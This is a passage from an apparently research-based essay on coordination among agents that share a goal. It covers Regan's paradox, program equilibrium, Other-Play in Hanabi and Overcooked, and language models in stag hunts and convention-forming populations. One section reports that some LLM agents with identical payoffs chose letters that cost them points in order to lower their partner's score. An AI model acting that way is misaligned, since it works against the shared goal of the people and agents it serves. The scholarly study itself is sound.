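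A copy still isn't a perfect act-utilitarian, as another of Regan's examples shows. In that game the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so each agent should always do the opposite of what the other does. Two copies always do the same thing, so they can get 3 or 0 but not 4. Something similar has already happened to AI agents. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that groups of four agents that received a shared identifier made such similar choices that they did worse than if nobody had taken part. Giving each agent a private random number removed the problem.

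Even with the original buttons, Whiff and Poof can't conclude that they should push just from being copies. If neither pushes, each has still done the best act given what the other did. If Whiff treats his own choice as evidence of his copy's, he compares 10 with 6 and pushes. But under act-utilitarianism, as Regan and his opponents understand it, what matters is the difference an act makes, and Whiff's act makes no difference to Poof's. An agent who counts the evidence is using another decision procedure. Both copies will push if their program contains that procedure, but otherwise they may both leave the buttons alone.

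### Programs that read each other

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 paper by Howard with the idea of players who choose programs instead of acts, where each program can respond to the text of the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked it out formally. His best-known program for the prisoners' dilemma compares the two texts. If the other player's program is identical to this one, it co-operates, and otherwise it defects. If both players submit it, both co-operate. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and does worse, so two selfish players have no reason to change. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so his programs always finish.

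This helps selfish players a great deal, since it makes co-operation stable where it wasn't. Whiff and Poof have a different problem, because pushing together was already stable, and so was the worse outcome in which neither pushes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player's act is a definite best reply to the other's, it remains one when the players submit programs that simply carry out those acts. If Poof's program is "don't push", Whiff can read all of it and still have no better reply than not pushing.

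Reading code can even make worse outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proves that for any outcome that gives each player at least what the other could hold him down to, some pair of programs will sustain it. Poof can hold Whiff to an average of 3.75, whichever act Whiff chooses, by pushing with probability 3/8. So two programs could agree to toss fair coins, for an average of 4, and respond to any other program by pushing with probability 3/8. A player who submitted a different program would then lower the average to 3.75. Two utilitarians would not want to write such programs, but if they had them, neither could improve the outcome alone.

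Comparing texts is also brittle. If Whiff and Poof each submit "push if the other program is identical, otherwise don't", but one of them types an extra space, neither pushes and they get 6.

### The default that does the work

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. With a small probability, his program co-operates outright. Otherwise it runs the partner's program and copies the result. He compares it with "tit for tat", the strategy for repeated games that begins by co-operating and then copies the other player's last move.

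Suppose Whiff and Poof both submit this program, with a 5 per cent chance of pushing outright. Whiff's program will probably run Poof's, which will probably run Whiff's again, but each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so it ends after twenty runs on average. The last program pushes, the one that was simulating it copies the push, and the push passes back up to Whiff. If *p* is the probability that either program pushes, then

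*p* = 0.05 + 0.95*p*,

which holds only if *p* = 1. They always push, and they get 10.

These programs avoid Regan's paradox by being slightly imperfect. In the button game, the best reply is to copy your partner. Oesterheld's program does this 95 per cent of the time, and in those cases it satisfies act-utilitarianism whatever its partner does. In the remaining 5 per cent it pushes without checking what its partner does. Against a partner who never pushes, this lowers the expected total from 6 units to 5.7.

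The goal appears nowhere in this program. If we change one word, so that with a 5 per cent chance it doesn't push and otherwise copies its partner, the equation becomes *p* = 0.95*p*, and *p* is 0. The two programs still read each other as thoroughly and halt as reliably, but they always get 6. If Whiff's program has the default "push" and Poof's has the default "don't push", Whiff pushes 51 per cent of the time and Poof 49 per cent. Because each program makes its own random draws, they often fail to match, and their average total is about 4, which is less than the 6 they would get if both had the wrong default, "don't push".

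The default is a convention, so two designers with the same verified goal can still choose different defaults. A designer who reasons "10 is more than 6, so the default should be to push" is following something like Gauthier's principle. This is a sensible way to write a program, but it goes beyond act-utilitarianism, and it works best if the other designer reasons the same way.

Programs that look for proofs behave similarly. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its partner will co-operate with it, and defects unless it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues had shown in 2022 that two such programs co-operate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each can find its proof only if the other does. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true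 if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. One can establish just by reading the two programs that both will co-operate if there is a short enough proof that they will. So there is such a proof, and the programs find it.

In the button game, if two programs each search for a proof that the other will push, and push if and only if they find one, then by Löb's theorem both push. If each program instead searches for a proof that the other will not push, and pushes unless it finds one, the same theorem implies that neither pushes. Whoever writes the programs therefore decides the result by choosing which proof they search for.

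### What later work adds

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that his copying program and a proof-searching one co-operate with each other in the prisoners' dilemma. Programs therefore don't need identical texts to co-operate, though both of these already tend towards co-operation.

Coordinating through simulation is harder in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program has to simulate two partners, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program has a 5 per cent chance of acting without simulating, each run starts 1.9 others on average. The simulations are certain to end only if that chance is at least 50 per cent, and a program that skipped simulation so often would respond poorly to what its partners would do.

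Practical agents won't usually have short, readable programs either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models read each other's code and respond to what it appears to mean, instead of using formal proof. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a set of probabilities about which program its partner is running. In their experiments with the prisoners' dilemma, clearer information made more co-operation possible. The familiar threshold still applies to Whiff, who should push if the probabilities he receives make it more than 3/8 likely that Poof's program will push.

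### Letting one partner go first

These programs get into difficulty because each one's act depends on the other's, but the difficulty goes away if one is settled first. Suppose Whiff's designer publishes a program he can't change, and Poof's designer reads it before writing his own. If Whiff's program is "push", Poof's designer gets 10 by writing "push" and 0 by writing "don't push". He will write "push" if he wants the best total and understands the buttons. Whiff's designer can work this out in advance, so he publishes "push".

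Poof's designer is now a perfect act-utilitarian in Regan's sense, since he would give the best reply to whatever Whiff's designer published. This isn't paradoxical, because the dependence runs only one way. Verifying the goal also matters, because Whiff's designer couldn't count on that reply if he thought Poof's designer might be selfish or malicious.

Poof's designer might miss the publication and leave his button alone. Publishing "push" then yields 10 only if he reads it, while publishing "don't push" yields 6 whether he reads it or not, so "push" is still right if the chance that he reads it is greater than 3/5. The two designers also need a rule for who publishes first. Any rule will do, because either order leads to 10, but if each waits to read the other's program, neither will ever write one.

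## Agents trained on a common reward, paired with unfamiliar partners

A designer can program an agent to push, but in reinforcement learning the agent tries out acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually comes to choose the acts that have scored well. Two agents that always receive the same reward are in a common-interest game, like Whiff and Poof, so experiments with such agents come closest to the philosophers' case. But Whiff knows what Poof wants and can reason from it, whereas a trained agent may have only the habits that earned high rewards with its training partner.

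Researchers test these agents in self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it was trained with, and in cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run on the same reward. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots trained together settle on one side, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

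### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes the nine from each other.

If each player randomly picks one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, they match one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. If both pull the lever that gives 0.9, they get 0.9 for certain. Agents trained in self-play learn to pull the same one of the nine and earn 1, but they fail when paired with agents from other training runs.

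This is a problem for the advice to do your part in the best pattern, because there are nine best patterns and following the advice means avoiding the only lever that the two strangers can be sure to agree on. Regan saw that people facing such a tie might do better to choose an inferior plan, and a team reasoner who compares the plans that the two can carry out will choose the 0.9 lever.

An act-utilitarian who estimates what her partner will do may not choose the 0.9 lever. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to pull any of the ten levers, the 0.9 lever has an expected payoff of 0.09 and each of the others 0.1, so she should pull one of the other nine. She should pull the 0.9 lever only if she thinks her partner has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pulling it. If each expects the other to pick among the nine at random, both are right to do the same, and they get 0.11 on average.

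### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues call the problem of doing well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting zero-shot coordination. They imagine several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, who can agree in advance on a method of training but not on what their agents will do. Their proposal, Other-Play, changes self-play as follows:

1. List the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any of the nine levers can swap places with any other.
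2. Before each training game, give each agent its own random relabelling.
3. Let the agents play. If both have the habit of pulling "lever 3", they now match only one time in nine, because the name refers to different levers.
4. Adjust the agents according to the shared reward, as in ordinary training, and repeat.

Always pulling the same one of the nine levers now earns 0.11 on average. Pulling the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9, because no relabelling can exchange it for a lever worth 1. The agents therefore learn to pull it, and do so with partners from other runs too.

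Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But the shared reward doesn't determine which method the designers use. If one used ordinary self-play instead, her agent would pull one of the nine levers and the pair would always get nothing. The designers still need an agreement, although one agreement about a training method can cover many games.

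### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a co-operative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand, and the game ends if they make three wrong plays. Players who share a code can use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

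For each method, the researchers trained twelve agents that differed in their random starting points and network designs. Some were also trained to predict whether a card could safely be played or discarded.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With the prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

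These agents were all highly skilled, scoring about 24 with their own partners. The ordinary ones failed with unfamiliar partners because their codes differed. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

The researchers then asked twenty members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the players had not agreed to any training method, so it suggests that avoiding arbitrary codes also helps agents coordinate with people.

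### Ties that Other-Play leaves

Other-Play requires the game to have a single best strategy once the relabellings are taken into account. Treutlein and colleagues show that a game may have several. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose.

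In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can use that success as a precedent in two ways. Both could repeat their choice, or both could switch to the other lever. Other-Play rates these strategies equally, and each gives an expected total of 0.5. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their expected total is −0.5.

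Treutlein and colleagues solved this by having each designer train many agents, rank them with the same fixed formula and keep the top one. They proved that this method is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues set it up. But they found it unsatisfactory, because any formula would work, and agreeing on an arbitrary one is much like agreeing on a lever. They preferred to let designers share only general ideas, such as a preference for simpler strategies, which would favour repeating. They admitted that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague.

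They also suggested that ties might explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi when Other-Play was used without the prediction task.

### Closing the gap in Hanabi

A much simpler change has since closed almost all of the gap. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random during training. After training, each agent always takes the act to which it gives the highest probability.

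| Number of players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the large bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. The best earlier method, designed specifically for zero-shot coordination, had scored 24.30.

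When agents act with little randomness, a code that happens to succeed early in training earns more reward, so they use it more and it becomes fixed. The bonus for randomness counteracts this. For an idealised form of training, Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus leads to the same strategies from any starting point, and that those strategies never depend on arbitrary labels.

But they might be poor strategies. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and the pair earns 10 if Bob guesses which it is and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game with a reward of 1. The light is useful only if both know which signal means "cat", so Alice should show a stranger the animal. If the penalty is 3, agents trained with a large bonus learn to do this and earn 7. If it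 is 8, they could still earn 2, but Alice learns to end the game for 1.

The randomness in training causes this. Bob sometimes guesses wrongly even when he can see the animal, so if showing it to him reduces the reward by 8, Alice should show it only if she thinks he is more than 95 per cent likely to guess correctly. She is like the traveller who waited for a taxi because she couldn't rely enough on the stranger's directions.

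In Yokai, another co-operative game, the same method closed the gap only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used Yokai to test whether Other-Play depends on details that independent designers might handle differently. They built 22 versions, discarded the 11 that played badly in self-play, and paired agents from the rest. Agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from other versions and 4.89 with partners from their own.

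This result is encouraging for designers who can agree on a method but not on its details. But one team wrote all the versions and tested one method in one game. Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with different bonuses were almost perfectly compatible only if the bonuses were high enough and close to each other. Designers who choose very different settings could still produce agents that coordinate poorly.

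### Kitchens and unfamiliar situations

Overcooked, another common test, puts two cooks in a small kitchen where they fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Agents from separate training runs often do badly together here too, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, attribute most of this to a different cause, which is that the agents face situations they never met in training. A new partner may walk a slightly different route or put a plate in an unusual place, and the agent may then stop doing anything useful.

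To test this, they collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together and started new training games from those situations. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so it couldn't learn the conventions of agents from other runs.

| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
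| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in three kitchens where it had been poor. I think this is strong evidence that limited experience caused most of the original failures. The gaps of 71 in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit could still reflect some real disagreement about conventions.

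Gessler and colleagues concluded that the old kitchens were a poor test of coordination and built new ones, in which a cook sometimes can't see the recipe and has to infer it from her partner's behaviour. Training in varied situations is not enough to produce good coordination there. Other-Play helped in some of the new kitchens, but every method they tried did poorly in many of them, especially where the partners had to establish a convention during the game.

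*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that the original kitchens have only one recipe, so an agent only has to account for its partner's position. It uses a kitchen with three recipes, where the agent has to infer which one its partner is making from the pot's contents and the ingredients the partner fetches. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) combines Other-Play with information about what the partner is attending to, in a kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on the five original kitchens, where a high score may mean mainly that an agent copes well with unfamiliar situations.

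### Language models at the card table

Language models that play Hanabi have learned from a vast amount of human writing instead of from millions of games with one partner. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for the best specialised programs.

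These scores came from teams made up of copies of one model, so a clash between separately formed habits probably doesn't explain them. The models were clearly weak at keeping track of the game. When the researchers stopped supplying deductions about the cards and had four of the strongest models keep their own notes, average scores fell by between 1.2 and 3.7 points. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in tracking the game.

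The researchers also mixed two models within teams. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between these averages. If the models had used incompatible codes, as the specialised agents of 2020 did, the mixed teams would probably have scored below both. The mixed teams may have avoided this because both models had learned ordinary human ways of giving hints. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models and did not test this explanation.

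### Partners who may not share the goal

In all the cross-play tests described so far, the partners had trained on the same reward, so conflicting goals can't explain the failures. The agents could not confirm that they shared a reward, but confirming it would not have been enough for a Hanabi player to work out what a hint meant.

*PopGen* (2026) comes closer to testing partners whose commitment is in doubt, because it paired Overcooked agents with cooks who would do only part of the job. When paired with a cook who filled the pot but never started it, agents trained in self-play fetched a dish about 22 times a game on average, never started the pot themselves, and served nothing. With a cook who would only fetch and serve finished soup, they never put an onion in the pot. Agents trained with *PopGen*'s more varied partners added about five onions a game with that cook, but they served less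 than one soup on average with the cook who only filled the pot.

An act-utilitarian would have done whatever the other cook left undone, whether or not she thought they shared a goal. The self-play agents failed because they had never learned to do this, so I would call it a failure of skill.

Designers can also be uncertain about what the shared game is. Anwar, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy ZSC*, drop the assumption that the game is common knowledge and argue that this adds a separate difficulty to zero-shot coordination. Suppose two designers want the same thing and both use Other-Play, but one describes the lever game correctly while the other mistakenly lists all ten levers as paying 1. The first designer's agent pulls the 0.9 lever, while the second's has no reason to prefer any lever and picks one at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.09.

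## Language-model agents given one shared goal

A designer can give a language model a goal by writing it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model can work from the stated goal, as Whiff does, but it also has habits learned from human writing. If two models coordinate, either the goal or the habits may explain it.

### Own score or total score

Many experiments give several agents the same payoffs without giving them the same goal. A common test is the stag hunt, in which hunting stag scores highest, but only if everyone does it, while hunting hare is safer. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents get 10 each if all hunt stag. Otherwise, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Each agent can broadcast one word beforehand, but is instructed that its sole objective is to maximise its own score.

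*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a stag hunt for ten agents who cannot talk to each other. An agent who hunts hare gets 12 for certain, and one who hunts stag gets 20 only if all ten do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts for pairs. In the standard one, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the riskier one, the payoffs are 5, 3, 4 and 0, in the same order.

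Suppose *p* is the chance that your partner in the standard version hunts stag. If you care only about your own score, stag is worth 4*p* and hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so you need *p* > 2/3. If you care about the total, stag is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and hare is worth 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so you need only *p* > 1/6. The same calculation for the other versions, treating the other players' choices as independent, shows how confident you must be in each of them:

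| Stag hunt | To maximise your own score | To maximise the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Two players, standard** | 67% | 17% |
| **Two players, riskier** | 75% | 25% |
| **Four players** | 67% | 42% |
| **Ten players** | 94% | 73% |

If a model's prompt tells it to maximise its own score, hunting hare in a stag hunt may be a sensible way to follow that instruction, so the choice is poor evidence about agents that want the best total payoff. Games in which both players always receive the same payoff avoid this problem, because the same acts then serve both aims.

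### Two copies of one model

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in seven kinds of two-player game, with between two and ten options. Two copies of a model chose at the same moment, without talking and without earlier rounds to learn from. The researchers told each copy to maximise its own reward and that the other player was running the same model. They rotated the order of the options so that a model would not seem to coordinate just by always choosing the first one.

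They scored each result on a scale where 1 is the best total and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. For Whiff and Poof, that equilibrium has each pushing with probability 3/8, for an average total of 3.75. If neither pushed, they would get 6 and score (6 − 3.75)/(10 − 3.75), or 0.36. Players can therefore get a positive score while settling for less than the best total.

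The two newest models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, including the matching game and the stag hunt. It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoners' dilemma, where each copy had an incentive to defect.

The other 11 models were small and had published weights, and their results varied widely. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, but several small models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different options. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice, which helps in a matching game but hurts when the choices must differ.

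GPT-5.6 Luna did well even when its copies had to choose different options. With two options, copies that cannot tell themselves apart will choose differently at most half the time, so these copies probably had some way to tell themselves apart. One was Player 1 and the other Player 2, which may have been enough, although the researchers did not test this.

Sinishaw and colleagues also had groups of four to six agents play in two teams. When each agent had three options, most of the small models scored below 0 in most of the games. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT because running them would have cost too much, so these tests don't show how the newest models would do in larger groups.

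### Matching without trying to match

Models can also match because they have similar habits, whether or not they are trying to match. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) separated habit from deliberate coordination by reusing questions from the two experiments that Bardsley and colleagues ran with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options and comes in three forms. In the first, the player picks an option. In the second, she guesses which option a partner chose. In the third, she and her partner both score if they choose the same option, and neither scores otherwise.

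The researchers asked each model each question 90 times, shuffling the options. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice gives about 1. The table shows averages across three Llama models and across two Qwen models, all with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
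| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed 65 per cent more in Amsterdam and 82 per cent more in Nottingham when they were trying to match than when they were simply picking. The models' agreement rose by only 7 to 13 per cent. The models matched about as well as people, or better, but most of their agreement was present even when no partner was mentioned, partly because repeated runs of a few similar models are more alike than fifty people are.

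Agents that agree because they share habits agree less reliably with agents whose habits differ. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched each other much more than models from different families did. They also found that people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions than a pool of seven models from three families.

One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner's choice mostly chose Florida. The models usually chose the first option listed, which doesn't help when partners see the list in different orders. When the prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, though less consistently when they were trying to match. With that prompt, their agreement when trying to match was 2.86, against 2.88 for people.

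When the researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer before answering, agreement stayed the same or fell. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. We would expect this from Gilbert's argument about Sally and Joe, because thinking harder about a partner who is thinking about you doesn't give you a reason to prefer one option.

These figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they may not describe the best models now.

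### Telling a model to want the best total

In another test, Aharon and colleagues gave gpt-oss the act-utilitarian's goal explicitly. Two players see a board with numbered discs and a square for each player. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players, without talking to the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value.

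An act-utilitarian, unlike a selfish player, doesn't care who gets each disc, only that the two assignments agree. The players can therefore agree on each disc in two equally good ways, just as drivers can all keep left or all keep right. The researchers paired the models with students' recorded choices and varied the instructions.

| Average total for both players | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
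| **Told to maximise its own payoff** | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| **No further instruction** | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| **Told to maximise the total** | 48.0 | 62.0 |

Telling the models to maximise the total added only about one point, whereas using the larger model added about 14. A model can infer from the goal that agreement matters, but it also has to predict which discs a student will give away, and the instruction contains no information about that.

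### Populations that settle on a name

In the matching questions and the disc game, the agents had no earlier rounds to learn from. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), had agents play many rounds with changing partners to see whether a convention would arise without anyone planning it.

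Each population usually had 24 copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, shuffled for each agent. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points given how the other player behaved, and listed the agent's last five games, including both players' choices. It described a game between two players and did not mention a population.

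Every population came to use a single letter. Three of the four models reached this point within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

The researchers studied how this happens using a choice between two letters, Q and M. An agent's first choice is close to random. In a test of Llama 3.1, an agent that had matched its partner in its first game repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. If the same two agents kept meeting, this habit would work badly at first, because after a failure each would switch to the letter the other had just used, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Random pairing helps because an agent's next partner has usually had different experiences.

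These letters resemble Lewis's conventions, since another letter would have worked as well and each agent's record gives it grounds to expect the same letter again. The experiment also partly answers Piper's complaint that Lewis never explained how a convention could begin. The agents had no earlier games to rely on, and their first precedents were accidental matches. But they treated a single success as a precedent because of how the models had been trained, not because of the payoffs, so the explanation still depends on a fact about the agents besides their goal.

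The agents' habits also influenced which letter won. With no games in memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, so it had almost no initial preference, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. A bias toward M appeared only in the third game, when an agent that had failed twice reacted differently depending on which letter it had tried first. Testing a single agent would not have revealed which letter the group would adopt.

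Agents with identical payoffs did not always co-operate either. Ashery and colleagues report that the agents often treated the other player as an opponent, and sometimes chose a letter that would lose them points in order to reduce the other's score. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not do this.

### How a few agents can change the convention

Once a population had settled on Q or M, the researchers added agents that always chose the other letter and counted how many it took for the whole population to switch.

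| Model | Population | Needed to replace Q | Needed to replace M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 11 | 16 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 0 | 10 |

An earlier experiment with people had found that a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about 25 per cent of the group. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents among them, although every agent remembered only successes with Q. People following one of Lewis's conventions would have had no reason to change.

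The other results need explaining too, because an ordinary agent seems to have good reason to resist switching. Suppose 5 agents in 24 always choose M and the rest use Q. Each ordinary agent should keep choosing Q, since 18 of its 23 possible partners do. But if it remembers only its last five games, then about 7 per cent of the time at least three of those five partners will have been committed to M. If it then switches, other agents become more likely to meet M and switch too. If every ordinary agent followed the majority of its last five partners, a committed group of about one in six would be enough to convert a large population.

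The ordinary agents are better off if they all switch from Q to M, because every pair then matches. While they keep choosing Q, only 181 of the 276 possible pairs match, or 66 per cent. Each act-utilitarian would be right to keep choosing Q as long as the others did, but Regan's co-operators, who plan together around people who won't change, would all switch at once.

### Miscoordination as a risk

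The population studies used harmless letters, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider what similar failures could do in practice. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to co-operate among agents with the same or nearly the same goal, conflict is a failure to co-operate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted co-operation.

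Agents share a goal only if they rank the outcomes in the same way, as in a common-interest game, which excludes two agents that each want a prize only one can win. Two people rarely share exactly one goal, since even team-mates may care who scores. A company that deploys several agents on one task can give them all the same goal, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise mainly in such cases. It could also arise between agents with different owners, such as two self-driving cars that would both lose far more from a crash than either could gain by getting ahead.

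A driving experiment shows how agents with a shared goal can fail to coordinate. Two copies of GPT-3.5 were trained on different driving rules, one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to them. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, but they followed different rules, each of which works when everyone follows it.

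GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and the researchers deliberately gave the two copies conflicting rules. The result therefore shows how much harm conflicting conventions can do, but not how often models' conventions conflict.

Agents can also miscoordinate while they are still learning. If several act at once and the result is bad, they may be unable to tell whose act was responsible, so they may correct the wrong act. Agents can also miscoordinate because they have no time to learn about each other or to talk.

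Hammond and colleagues think these problems will tend to shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. If agents have the same preferences and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust. They still have to notice that they need to coordinate, and to use the same words for the same acts. They may also have to act in a split second, or be unable to share private information.

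### Several agents on one task

Many current systems split a task among several language-model agents that can message each other, so the agents have both a shared goal and a way to talk. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* collects more than 1,600 records of such systems from seven software frameworks. The researchers studied 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of fault in three categories: faults in how the designers set up the system and the task, poor checking of the results, and inter-agent misalignment.

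*ToMAS* (2026) explains that the name covers cases in which agents fail to track or properly respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. The name does not mean that the agents had different goals. Agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine what each of them knows.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) finds inter-agent misalignment in 53.3 per cent of the records and a fault of some kind in 75.3 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the records with a fault include inter-agent misalignment. The other two fault categories appear in 58.1 and 55.2 per cent of the records. A record with any fault therefore has faults from 2.2 of the three categories on average, so these figures do not show that inter-agent misalignment caused 71 per cent of the failures.

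The figure also depends on how much work the agents hand to each other. If each handover went wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, a job with seven handovers would have at least one fault 52 per cent of the time. Agents that usually understand each other could therefore still produce a high rate per record. The records come from five models, and the rates may be lower with newer ones.

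These faults are more like Asha's mistake about Bruno's fallback than Whiff's uncertainty about Poof. The agents could have talked, but one did not pass on or use information the other needed. A stronger commitment to the shared goal would not correct such a mistake.

### Testing what knowledge of a partner's goal adds

These experiments leave open how much an agent gains from knowing that its partner shares its goal. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that its partner was a copy, so they had no comparison group without this information. The matching questions come closer to testing the effect. When players guess, their prompt offers the partner no reward for matching, but when they coordinate, both players gain from a match. Agreement among the Llama models was about a quarter higher when they coordinated than when they guessed. Among the Qwen models it was 5 per cent higher on the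 Amsterdam questions and 1 per cent higher on the Nottingham ones. The researchers varied only the information in the prompt, which the models had no way to check.

A better test could use the standard two-player stag hunt and tell every agent to maximise the total. The experimenters would vary only what each agent learns about its partner:

1. Nothing.
2. The partner's own assurance that it wants the best total.
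3. The instructions that the partner received, shown by the experimenters.
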